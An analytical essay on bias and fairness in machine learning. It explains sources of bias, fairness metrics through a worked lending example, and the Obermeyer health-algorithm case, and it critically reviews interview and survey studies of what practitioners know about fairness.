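# What machine-learning teams do not know about bias and fairness, and how it affects the systems they build

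## Fairness, bias and the teams that build machine-learning systems

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. Lenders use it to predict who will repay a loan, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to identify patients who need extra care. The resulting *model* can be wrong more often about one group of people than about another, or can favour one group for indefensible reasons. Research on fairness in machine learning studies how that happens and how to prevent it. Since about 2019, a growing part of that research has examined how the people who build models understand fairness and what they check.

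*Bias*, in this field, means a systematic skew in data, in a model or in a person's judgement that can disadvantage some group. *Fairness* is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences are unjustified, and official statements seldom help. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Fairness*, quote Microsoft's principle that "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which an engineer cannot test. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) discusses a similarly vague sample requirement, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly whatever their financial background. Developers must guess what to measure, and read literally, the requirement would prevent the lender from considering income at all.

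### Who is on the team

A *practitioner* is anyone who helps develop a machine-learning product, including designers and product managers as well as engineers and data scientists. Some studies use a narrower definition. Pant and colleagues, for instance, counted only people in technical jobs.

The two central trades, data science and software engineering, involve different training. Data scientists mostly learn statistics and how to fit models to datasets they are given. Software engineers learn to build and run whole systems with limited money and information. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations and found that organisations combined the two trades in widely varying ways. One team of eight was building a health product for a government client. Its only data scientist felt somewhat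 isolated, and the team got feedback only when something went wrong. Another organisation made a quality-control system for its own production line but left the model to four data scientists at a different company, and the two companies' dealings were distant and formal.

Job titles in machine-learning teams are a poor guide to who does what. In *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), an interview study in the semiconductor industry, one participant said data scientists do everything from extracting the data to building the model because most teams lack more specialised staff. Specialists also seldom handle a project's requirements, which state what the system must achieve. In the practitioner survey in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), about 56% of respondents said the project lead handles requirements and 55% named the data scientists,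 while only 11% named a requirements engineer. If a fairness goal is to enter the project early, the project lead or a data scientist will probably have to think of it.

*Appendix A* of the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the people who should help design an AI system, including domain experts, socio-cultural analysts, lawyers and members of the communities that the system will affect. A team of eight with one data scientist falls far short of that range. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of practitioners, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report that some companies have created dedicated posts for ethics specialists, policy analysts and engineers in *responsible AI*. The industry uses that term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

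### From a problem to a running system

The team first frames the problem by turning an aim, such as lending to people who will repay, into something a model can predict. It then collects data, choosing a population to sample, the *features* (the facts it records about each person) and the *labels* (the outcomes the model will learn to predict). It trains several candidate models on part of the data and evaluates the best on a part it has kept back. Finally, it deploys the model, often after setting a threshold, since many models output a probability and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a yes. Teams working with generative AI have further stages, such as fine-tuning a pre-trained model and designing its prompts (*The Gold in Bias*, 2026).

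Bias can get in anywhere along this route. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sorted the entry points into six:

- Historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they record is not one the team wants to reproduce. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search for "CEO" could match that figure exactly and still reinforce a stereotype.
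- Representation bias: the sample has too few of some people. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, came from the United States and 1% from China, and a classifier trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India.
- Measurement bias: a feature or label stands in badly for the thing the team cares about, as arrests do for crime.
- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones, such as men and women in whom the same illness takes a different course.
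- Evaluation bias: the test data have gaps of their own, or the team picks the wrong yardstick.
- Deployment bias: people use the finished system in ways its builders did not plan for, as when a judge reads a risk score in an unexpected way.

A bad label caused one of the best-documented cases of unfairness in a system. Many American health systems use commercial prediction software to help choose which patients with complex needs will join programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the scores that one such product had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with the patients' records. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. They found that at that score Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses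 than White patients (4.8 conditions against 3.8), which meant that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

The developers used predicted cost to measure who needed care. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and they track illness. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and a model that predicts spending will rank them too low. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

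Collecting more claims from the same hospital would not have helped this model, because the new claims would have carried the same skew. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented colleagues. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women, so she collects more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. The other has a hiring model that gives women low ratings. He notices the disparity but doesn't know where it comes from, so he copies her remedy, and it doesn't work. His labels are ratings by human assessors who had marked women down, and collecting more of those ratings only repeats the pattern.

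### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that it is illegal or usually considered wrong to use as a basis for treating people unequally. In lending, Boufaied and colleagues classify race and gender as sensitive attributes, and credit score and income as legitimate facts about the applicant.

A *proxy* is an ordinary feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about a sensitive attribute. (Obermeyer and colleagues also use the word in a different sense, for a stand-in label, such as cost used in place of illness.) One proxy may carry very little information. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Those visits alone cannot reliably predict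 a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals, which together predict it with good accuracy. Deleting the sensitive column from the data is therefore not enough to stop a model from relying on sex, because retraining will tend to produce much the same rule from the remaining features.

A proxy can also be easy to see. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in its *Assurance of Discontinuance* with the student lender Earnest (2025), alleged that the company's model for refinancing loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at the college they attended. Staff picked the model's variables and weights by hand, and used this variable until September 2017. The default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the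 allegations and settled for $2.5 million.

### Four rates and three fairness measures

Testing for such effects involves counting decisions and outcomes. Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses each applicant, and the lender could also find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid. Real lenders cannot find this out, which seriously limits real checks. Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. The bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) means "among", so the expression is the share of approvals among applicants who would repay.

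- Selection rate, here the approval rate, is the share of all applicants whom the model approves: P(Ŷ = 1).
- True positive rate is the share of approvals among those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).
- False positive rate is the share of approvals among those who would not: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0).
- Precision turns the condition round. It is the share who repay among those whom the model approves: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1).

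Accuracy, the best-known figure of all, is simply how often the model is right: P(Ŷ = Y).

Suppose the applicants now come from two groups. Group A has 100 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. The model approves 60 applicants from this group, and 54 of them repay. Group B has 200 applicants, 60 of whom would repay. The model approves 60 applicants from this group, and 48 of them repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
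|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Approved, repay | 54 | 48 |
| Approved, do not repay | 6 | 12 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 6 | 12 |
| Refused, would not have repaid | 34 | 128 |
| Accuracy | 88/100 = 88% | 176/200 = 88% |
| Selection rate | 60/100 = 60% | 60/200 = 30% |
| True positive rate | 54/60 = 90% | 48/60 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 6/40 = 15% | 12/140 = 8.6% |
| Precision | 54/60 = 90% | 48/60 = 80% |

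A careful team that computed accuracy separately for each group would find 88% for both and might well stop checking. The figures match because group B contains so many people who would not repay, and the model's 128 correct refusals among them offset its worse record with those who would.

A *fairness measure* compares a model's behaviour across groups. Three common ones use the rates in the table, with G standing for the group.

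*Demographic parity* requires the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g), to be the same for every group g. Fairlearn is a free toolkit that computes fairness measures and applies corrections. Its guide, *Common fairness metrics*, expresses any shortfall from parity as the difference between the highest and lowest rates (here 30 percentage points) or as the ratio of the lowest to the highest (here 0.5).

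*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) is the same for every group, for both y = 1 and y = 0. Here the true positive rates differ by 10 points and the false positive rates by 6.4 points, and Fairlearn reports the larger gap. *Equal precision* requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = g) to be the same for every group, but the model's precision also differs by 10 points between groups.

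An applicant in group B who would repay has a 20% chance of being refused, twice the chance in group A. An applicant who would not repay is more likely to get a loan in group A, so both kinds of error favour that group. The lender will mostly notice that loans to group B go bad twice as often, because wrongly refused applicants leave no repayment record.

The gap in approval rates is the largest of these and the hardest to interpret. In each group the model approves exactly as many people as would repay, so a model that made no mistakes would have the same approval rates of 60% and 30%. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a university course text, explains that a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity when groups differ in their true share of positives. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives a reason to hesitate before ignoring this measure. If employers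 discriminate against disabled people, disabled borrowers will find it harder to repay, and a measure that takes repayment as given will not detect this. The team therefore needs to know why group B repays less often, which requires knowledge about society that the table does not contain. The team also cannot avoid choosing between the measures, because no model that approves anyone can meet all three while the groups' repayment rates differ.

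### Awareness, knowledge and attitude

Suppose the lender puts this model into use. Perhaps nobody on the team thought about fairness, or somebody compared the two accuracies and was satisfied. Or perhaps a data scientist found the gap in true positive rates, but the team chose to meet the launch date rather than fix it.

Deng and colleagues have separate terms for what was missing in each case. *Awareness* is recognising that an issue such as fairness exists and matters to the organisation, whether or not it is one's own job. *Knowledge* is the skill and training needed to deal with the issue in practice. *Attitude* is how much practitioners and their organisations value the issue when it competes with speed to market or a more accurate model. A team can have one of these without the others, and the review warns that awareness may rise without a matching rise in knowledge. Other obstacles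 fall outside all three. For example, the lender may have no record of who belongs to which group, or the person who found the gap may have no power to delay the launch.

These failures are hard to tell apart from outside. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the data scientists in the hospital case may not have realised how far unequal access to care would distort a prediction of cost, and that compliance staff may have known too little about fairness measures to catch it. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because scores and medical records cannot show what the developers knew. The same doubt applies to the Earnest case. According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one. The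 staff may not have known how to judge a criterion, or they may have known and nobody made them do it. A training course might help with the first problem but would be wasted on the second. It is therefore unclear how much of a team's failure to pursue fairness is due to what its members do not know.

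## What 22 practitioners said they did not know

In 2023 Aastha Pant and colleagues at Monash University in Melbourne and the University of Oulu in Finland interviewed 22 people who build AI systems and asked what made it hard to build a fair one. They report that ten of the 22 were unable to understand the concept of bias or fairness. The study is small, but the researchers attached participant numbers (P1 to P22) to nearly every finding, so readers can follow one person's answers from question to question. The paper came out as a preprint in 2024, and Pant's page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists a 2025 version in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*.

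### Who took part

The researchers advertised for participants on LinkedIn and Twitter. Three people volunteered, and the other 19 came forward after the researchers offered a 50 Australian dollar voucher. Because payment can attract people who only claim to have the right background, the researchers used a questionnaire to ask candidates how long they had worked on AI systems, and rejected anyone with no experience. The questionnaire did not test what candidates knew about fairness. In the interview, the researchers asked each participant about an unfair system from their own work, including how they had discovered the bias and whether the system went into use anyway.

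Thirteen participants lived in Australia, three in Nepal, and one each in India, Israel, Japan, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. Seventeen were men and five were women. Nine had worked on AI systems for two years or less. Most were machine-learning engineers, AI engineers or data scientists. The study included only people in technical jobs, so it provides no evidence about how well product managers, lawyers or compliance officers understand fairness, although some of them decide whether a system launches.

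Each interview lasted 40 to 45 minutes. The interviewers asked a series of questions about bias before asking what the participant would consider fair. That order probably affected the answers, since someone who has just been discussing bias is likely to say that fairness is the lack of it. It may also explain why participants kept coming back to bias whatever the question, which Pant and colleagues found interesting.

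### How the researchers sorted the answers

The researchers analysed the transcripts with a form of *grounded theory*, a method in which researchers draw their categories from what people said instead of fixing them beforehand. They gave passages short labels, such as "access to limited data" and "lack of data access". They merged labels with nearly the same meaning into a concept, such as "gaining access to datasets" for these two, and then grouped related concepts into a category. They developed the concepts and categories from the first 13 interviews and coded the other nine to fit them. Pant led the coding, and the other three researchers helped settle the categories.

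The challenges fell into three categories. Process-related challenges arise during development, resource-related challenges concern data, equipment and staff, and team-related challenges concern what the practitioners know.

| Category | Challenge | Participants who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Process-related | Getting access to datasets | 4 |
| | Matching training data to the real world | 7 |
| | Reconciling fairness with technical limits and deadlines | 6 |
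| | Detecting bias in data | 7 |
| | Correcting bias in data | 4 |
| | Following policies and regulations | 5 |
| Resource-related | Obtaining suitable datasets | 14 |
| | Obtaining hardware and other technology | 3 |
| | Having enough people | 2 |
| Team-related | Understanding bias or fairness | 10 |
| | Understanding what an AI system is doing | 2 |

More participants complained about datasets than about their own understanding. Ten had trouble with bias or fairness, and all but P2, an AI engineer with less than a year's experience, also named other obstacles. P9 and P19, for instance, both said that deadlines made a working model the priority. Nobody examined the participants' systems, so the study cannot show whether those ten built less fair systems than the other 12.

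Pant and colleagues write that a majority of participants struggled to grasp bias and fairness, but they list only ten of the 22 by participant number. Two people had trouble understanding AI systems, and one of them, P15, was already among the ten, so the whole team-related category comes to 11, exactly half. That share is also not a reliable estimate for practitioners in general. Even if the 22 had been drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the ten who struggled with bias and fairness would run from about 27% to 65%. They were not a random sample, since they chose to answer an advertisement, most of them for a voucher, and more than half lived in one country.

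Inexperience does not seem to be the explanation. Seven of the 13 people with more than two years' experience reported trouble understanding bias or fairness, compared with three of the nine with less. Three of the four people with more than five years' experience also reported trouble, as did three of the four with doctorates. The numbers are far too small to establish that experience makes people less sure of themselves, but they don't support the idea that the problem goes away with experience.

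### Three problems under one label

According to the researchers, participants attributed the difficulty to a lack of domain knowledge, the absence of a common approach among practitioners, and a lack of awareness. The researchers do not report how many people named each cause, but they quote three of the ten, who describe quite different problems.

P19, an AI engineer in Vietnam, said that fairness was hard to understand and that he was "not intellectual enough to be in a position to define fairness". He added that other people might define it differently from him. He was right, and a textbook would confirm that definitions differ rather than give him a single one.

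P4, a data scientist in India with more than five years' experience, spoke only about disagreement. He said that people think and approach problems differently, and called this "one more reason for not understanding the bias problems" in his team's systems. He may have had a clear idea of bias that his colleagues did not share.

P9, a data scientist in Australia, worked mostly with sensor data. He said that "we might not have like a very clear view of biases", compared with people who work on language. He had a doctorate and more than five years' experience, and he also argued that no model can be perfectly fair because real data are imperfect, so a team can only reduce bias to an acceptable level. He evidently understood the general idea of bias but seems not to have known what it would look like in sensor readings. He may instead have thought that sensor data are mostly free of bias, which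 would be a lack of awareness, but the quotation is too short to tell. Physical measurements can leave people out. P15, who worked on projects involving the human body, said it was hard to get data on people at the extremes of weight and height.

The lender with groups A and B could run into each of these problems. A data scientist who has never heard of a true positive rate is missing a concept, and an afternoon's teaching would supply it. If everyone on the team knows the measures, but one engineer wants equal approval rates and another wants equal true positive rates, somebody has to decide, because more teaching will not settle the disagreement. Teaching might even have started it, since people who know only one measure can't disagree about which to use. A team that has agreed on a measure may still have to ask somebody who knows the borrowers why group B repays less often.

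Pant and colleagues recommend that practitioners get more training on bias and fairness and learn more about the domain they work in. This is sensible advice for P19, and learning about the domain might help P9. The advice would do little for P4, because an engineer who takes a course alone comes back to colleagues whose views still differ.

The summary that ten people were "unable to understand" bias or fairness is also too strong. All 22 participants gave some account of what a fair system is. *What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same interviews, reports that all 22 also described what bias is. The ten therefore had some notion of both, though they may not have trusted it or known how to apply it.

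### Why "team-related" is a misleading name

Pant and colleagues define team-related challenges as those that result from practitioners' "own limitations or shortcomings". Despite the category's name, they put several teamwork problems in other categories. P12 and P15 said that they had too few people, which counts as a resource-related challenge. So does a complaint from P3, a research scientist in Thailand, that other teams sometimes collected the data and her team did not know what it was getting.

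The case of P7, an AI engineer in Australia, shows why the distinction matters. She was one of the ten. She also said that she had no medical background, that some features she had never thought about could cause bias, and that her team asked doctors and professors when it was in doubt. Her team could therefore get at least some of the knowledge she lacked. If a knowledge gap is the difference between what a task needs and what the team has or can get, P7's team may have had a much smaller gap than she did. The researchers interviewed people one at a time about their own difficulties, so they could count individuals who felt unsure but not teams that lacked the knowledge they needed. The study also contains little about how team members pool what they know.

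### What participants meant by a fair system

Ten participants defined a fair system as one without bias, and 13 defined it by attributes it should have. P14 did both. Five people said a fair system is accurate, and four said it is transparent or can explain its outputs. P3 said its results are reproducible, and P6 said it uses enough data.

Pant and colleagues compare these answers with the published principles of governments and of companies such as Google and IBM. Those principles describe fairness mostly as avoiding bias, list transparency separately, and do not treat accuracy as part of fairness. The researchers conclude that many practitioners' understanding differs from the official one. They are right, but the official definitions are a weak standard. P9's answer, that a fair model "is not skewed and not biased", agrees with them but leaves "skewed" and "biased" undefined. Of the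 six people's definitions that the researchers quote, only P14's mentions treating groups fairly, and an engineer could not test a model against any of them.

The answers about accuracy are easier to judge. "Fair model should be 100% accurate", said P8, a machine-learning engineer in Nepal. A model that was right about everybody would make no errors that could fall more heavily on one group. But real models make errors, and, as in the lender's case, the accuracy figure can hide who suffers from them. P7 wanted a model to do about as well on new data as on the data it had seen. Data scientists use that comparison to catch *overfitting*, in which a model has memorised its training examples and performs badly on anything else, but a model that passes this check can still treat one group much worse than another.

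Ten of the practitioners said they had trouble understanding the subject. Three of the five who equated fairness with accuracy (P8, P16 and P22) were not among them, nor were eight of the 13 who defined fairness by attributes. P14 was among the ten, yet he described looking for segments of the data where his measures went up or down, and then checking whether the model had too few examples from those segments. This is close to what he would find in a fairness textbook, provided that the segments correspond to groups of people.

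So the count of ten includes only people who noticed a gap in their understanding and mentioned it. The researchers asked an open question about challenges and did not test anyone's knowledge. Some people with larger gaps than P14's were probably unaware of them, in which case the study understates the problem. It could also overstate the problem in places, if some of the ten were modest people who knew as much as anyone else.

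When the interviewers asked whom an unfair system affects and how, 11 participants mentioned financial losses for the organisation, and ten said that users would get a flawed product. Only four mentioned discrimination or emotional distress, even though the study was about fairness. The other 18 may well have known that unfair systems can discriminate, since people tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. But many of them seem to have thought of an unfair system mainly as one that works badly.

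### What participants did about unfairness

Every participant described doing something to make systems fair, though some gave little detail. P2, for example, said he tried to stay conscious of unconscious biases. The most common method by far was rebalancing the training data, which 17 of the 22 had done. This usually meant *data augmentation*, in which engineers create extra examples from the ones they have. P22, a data scientist in the United States who worked with sound, stretched or compressed her recordings to make more of the kinds she had too few of.

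Rebalancing data was the most popular remedy, and the people who had trouble understanding bias or fairness used it about as often (eight of ten) as the others did (nine of 12). This is probably because rebalancing is a routine technique that requires no view about fairness. Engineers also use it when, for example, a dataset contains few fraudulent payments and many honest ones. It is mostly unclear from the interviews whether the 17 who rebalanced were balancing groups of people or just categories of data. Even balancing groups would not have fixed a bad label like the hospital model's.

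Ten participants looked for bias by running the model on test data. P1, an AI engineer in Nepal, said this step was mandatory because the team would not otherwise know whether the model was biased. But a standard test produces one set of figures for everyone in the data combined, and P1 did not mention splitting the results by group.

Eight participants tried to ensure fairness by using evaluation measures to look for inaccuracy. Only two of them, P7 and P8, had defined fairness as accuracy. Three others, P9, P10 and P15, had defined it as the absence of bias but still checked accuracy. In all, 11 of the 22 used accuracy to define fairness or to check for it. One reason may be that their tools and training had already led them to measure accuracy, although the researchers did not ask about this.

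Two other studies found similar confusion. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, some of whom at first confused fairness with accuracy and found the concept ambiguous. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leca and colleagues (2025) interviewed a different 22 practitioners and found that definitions of fairness remained hard to interpret and apply. The two studies share an author, but neither involved Pant's group.

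### Not knowing what the system has learned

Two participants, P11 and P15, had trouble understanding why their AI systems produced the results they did, and they thought this made it harder to build fair systems. P15, an AI engineer in Japan, said a model is sometimes too complex for its builders to know what it is measuring.

P15's team did not have enough photographs of people for the system it was building, so it augmented the data with artificial images. These did not match real photographs closely enough, and the model learned to tell the two apart. P15 called this an eye-opener, because the artificial data had introduced a bias of its own. P10, a machine-learning engineer with a doctorate, also knew of the general risk. He said that no augmentation technique can guarantee that the enlarged dataset matches the real world. Both men still used augmentation, the remedy most of the sample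 relied on.

P15's team needed to know how a model can exploit an accidental difference in its training data, and needed a way to check whether theirs had. A course on the meaning of fairness would not have warned them. A more experienced engineer might have known about the risk, but even well-trained builders of a complex model often cannot see which features of an image it relies on, so the problem is partly a limit of the technology. Pant and colleagues count it as a limitation of the practitioner, which seems a little harsh. Only two people reported the problem, so the study cannot show how common it is. None of the four practitioners who wanted a fair system to be transparent named it as a challenge.

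### Whether the finding was new

Pant and colleagues' claim that their findings on team-related challenges set their study apart from earlier research is too broad. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of 27 earlier studies, had already named lack of ethical knowledge as one of the main reasons AI ethics was immature in practice, and reported that managers and technical staff were unaware of the moral complexity of AI systems.

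Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, then surveyed practitioners and lawmakers about the review's list of 15 challenges. Between September 2021 and April 2022, they collected 99 usable responses from 20 countries. Lack of ethical knowledge ranked first, with 81.8% of respondents agreeing that it was a challenge. Pant's group cite this survey in their companion paper. Missing domain knowledge had also come up before. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Madaio and colleagues found in 2022 that teams with no process for consulting domain experts or the people affected relied on their members' own experiences to decide which groups to check.

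The survey's 81.8% figure is probably less informative than it appears. The survey asked about AI ethics as a whole, of which fairness is one part, and lawyers were the largest occupational group, at 29% of respondents. It also gave people a ready-made list, and people more readily agree that a field lacks knowledge than volunteer that they lack it themselves. In the interviews, ten people who build AI systems brought up their own difficulty with bias or fairness without being prompted, which makes their answers more informative than their number suggests.

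The older survey by Khan and colleagues was more precise in one respect, because it listed lack of ethical knowledge, differing interpretations of ethical principles, and lack of technical understanding as separate challenges. The later study put all three in one category, although the interviews with P19, P4 and P15 contain an example of each.

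## How common the gap is and how it has changed since 2019

Pant's 22 interviews cannot show how many practitioners have trouble understanding bias and fairness. The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 studies on responsible AI as a whole, not only fairness. They conclude that practitioners have become more aware that these issues matter but often still lack the knowledge to deal with them. Both conclusions are probably right, but the evidence for increased awareness is better because a few researchers have compared awareness at two points in time, while very few have tested knowledge at all.

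### What the 161 studies can show

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer-science databases for words such as "fairness" and "interview", ran simpler searches in databases from other disciplines, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They kept only peer-reviewed papers in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people working on AI in industry. All nine reviewers had written qualifying papers, so they were partly reviewing their own findings, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

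That field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. The reviewers stopped collecting papers in August 2025. Most of the studies they found concern systems that make predictions rather than generative AI. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants, while 28 papers used surveys.

In more than 120 of the 161 papers (about three-quarters), researchers found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, including some whose job was responsible AI. This figure counts papers rather than people, so a study with 22 participants counts once whether ten of them had trouble or all 22 did. Researchers in this field also tend to ask about challenges, and most people can think of one when asked. The reviewers do not break the figure down by year, so it cannot show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

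The reviewers give the same figure, more than 120 papers, for the rival explanation that companies put responsible AI behind other development work. If each count is at least 121, at least 81 papers must report both problems. So at least two-thirds of the papers that found a lack of knowledge also found a lack of priority, and the counts alone cannot show which problem stopped people from doing the work.

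Most of this research also comes from a few Western countries. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia. (The review puts the United States' share at about 80% of papers in one passage and 38% in another.) From this limited evidence, Deng and colleagues report that technically trained people in Asia were often enthusiastic about new technology and played down responsible AI. They cite Di's 2023 comparison, in which US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped it would narrow income gaps between regions. The reviewers take this as a sign of low awareness in China, but the Chinese practitioners may have had a different kind of unfairness in mind, since income gaps between regions are also a fairness concern.

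### How awareness rose

In studies published between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work until they took part in the study. Some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Teams that did test for fairness usually did so after a public incident, or because one person pushed for it. In more recent studies, even participants with no formal responsibility for fairness could explain why it matters, and after 2023 many described established procedures for testing.

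This comparison is between studies of different people, so some of the change may come from who took part. Two researchers made closer comparisons. One of them, Oldfield at the London School of Economics, repeated an earlier survey about fairness. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) had interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about what they needed to build fairer products. Deng and colleagues report in their review that a larger share of Oldfield's respondents saw fairness as an important concern in modelling, but they don't say how much larger. Oldfield took the increase as evidence of "a general move within the practitioner community to prioritize fairness". As Oldfield acknowledges, the second survey also reached different people in a different way, which may account for some of the increase.

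Vaast (2025) avoided the problem of differing samples by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, practitioners with and without much experience of responsible AI felt that their field had come to treat AI ethics as an important issue. But they had also gained three years of experience between interviews, and the first interview may have made them notice the subject more. The finding also concerns their opinion of the field rather than their own knowledge.

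How practitioners learned about responsible AI may explain why their knowledge did not keep up with their awareness. In the United States and Britain, many first heard of it when their employers introduced policies on it. In Europe, people often mentioned data-protection law, and in Australia the government's AI ethics principles. An engineer can learn from a company announcement that fairness matters without learning how to compare true positive rates. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab describe a similar gap between awareness and action in public-health research.

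### Practitioners who had not signed up to discuss fairness

People who already care about fairness are more likely to volunteer for a study of it, and they probably know more about it than their colleagues. Boufaied and colleagues tried to avoid this by advertising for people with experience of AI projects without mentioning fairness. About 102 people expressed interest on LinkedIn, though around 40% later dropped out. The researchers rejected anyone whose knowledge of AI was only theoretical, and added five personal contacts. The final 26 participants had between six months and 18 years of experience, averaging about four and a half years.

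The interviewers asked participants early on what fairness meant to them. One research specialist, who had worked on projects in Germany and Morocco, replied, "first time I hear about fairness". Others confused fairness with accuracy or robustness. The researchers do not say how many, but they describe those who still confused these concepts after giving examples as a minority.

One of that minority, P23, an AI researcher in Pakistan with two years' experience, first said that fairness is when data are accurate, and that fair data make a fair model. According to the researchers, many participants who later showed that they understood the subject had said much the same. P23's misunderstanding became clear only when the interviewer asked for an example from his work, and he described a Covid-19 dataset and said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". A questionnaire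 that asked only for a definition, or only whether he was familiar with fairness, would not have revealed this misunderstanding.

More senior people could also be confused. P11, a professor of computer science with 18 years' experience, knew how to compare false positive rates between groups but also named the F1-score as a main fairness measure. The F1-score combines precision and the true positive rate into one number, and unless someone calculates it separately for each group, it measures fairness no better than accuracy does.

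When participants did not know the term, the interviewers explained it and gave an example, such as a system that favours wealthy people. P23's answers improved after this. Boufaied and colleagues write that participants moved from initial confusion to a more nuanced understanding during the interview. Some of that nuance must have come from the interviewers, so the later answers are weaker evidence than the first ones of what practitioners know at work. Still, the improvement suggests that a few minutes of explanation can teach the basic idea.

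When asked how they promoted fairness, all of the last 14 participants gave answers that the researchers classed as an absence of formal techniques. That classification may be too harsh for some of them. P21, who worked on chatbots in Iran, described test cases in which she gave her chatbot the same query from Christians and Muslims and checked that the results were equal, which is a fairness test. People can therefore understate their skill as well as overstate it, especially if they have never learned the vocabulary.

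The interviews also add to the scarce evidence from Asia, since 15 of the 26 participants discussed projects there. The participants were spread over 23 countries, so the interviews cannot show whether confusion is more common in one place than another. They do show that it also occurs outside the countries where most of the research has taken place.

### Two surveys in which practitioners rated themselves highly

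Surveys by a group at the University of Salerno in Italy reported more favorable results. For *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) recruited practitioners in May and June 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept 117 of the 197 responses. Of these respondents, 53 called themselves skilled or highly experienced in projects where fairness mattered, 46 put themselves in the middle, and 18 said their experience was limited.

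The recruitment largely explains this. The researchers wanted to learn from people who had dealt with fairness, so they asked anyone without such experience not to take part. They removed the answers of 32 people who responded anyway but said they had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the results therefore describe people with fairness experience, not practitioners in general.

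The survey also asked about three families of fairness definition. Statistical definitions, such as demographic parity, compare rates between groups. Similarity-based definitions require a system to treat similar individuals alike, and causal definitions ask whether a sensitive attribute influenced the decision. Ferrara and colleagues report that 86 of the 117 participants had used at least one of the three. They also describe the same 86 people as familiar with all three, a much stronger claim. At least 65 participants rated the statistical definitions as clear or very clear. Nobody tested whether they could tell these definitions apart, and a clear rating doesn't show understanding, since P23 would presumably have given his own definition the same rating.

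Some respondents may have overstated their knowledge, though the evidence is slight. The researchers asked about five fairness tools, including one from the consultancy PwC. Only 37 people said they had no experience with PwC's toolkit, while the other 80 claimed at least some. But 46 people had no idea at which stages of development the toolkit would be useful, so at least nine of those who claimed experience with it could not say when to use it.

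Despite their experience, participants ranked fairness below most other qualities of a system, such as accuracy and security. There were exceptions, such as law, where they put fairness above accuracy. In medicine, where the hospital model had caused harm, they considered fairness much less important than most of the other qualities, although only 14 people answered for medicine and the sciences together. If participants understood fairness as well as they said, the low ranking seems to reflect their attitude more than ignorance.

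For the second survey, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware practices from developers’ perspective*, dropped the requirement for fairness experience and asked only for machine-learning experience. They listed 28 fairness practices from the research literature and had practitioners rate how much each one helps, how often people apply it and how much effort it takes. They split the list into three questionnaires to keep the task short. They kept 155 responses, but there may be fewer than 155 respondents because people could fill in more than one questionnaire. Most respondents were early in their careers, with 59% having spent one to three years in their current role. Three-quarters were in Europe, and one response (0.6%) came from Asia.

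Respondents could answer "I have no idea" to any question. They did so in 4.2% of answers about how much a practice helps, 4.3% of those about how often people apply it, and 5% of those about effort. Voria and colleagues conclude that most participants were knowledgeable about the practices.

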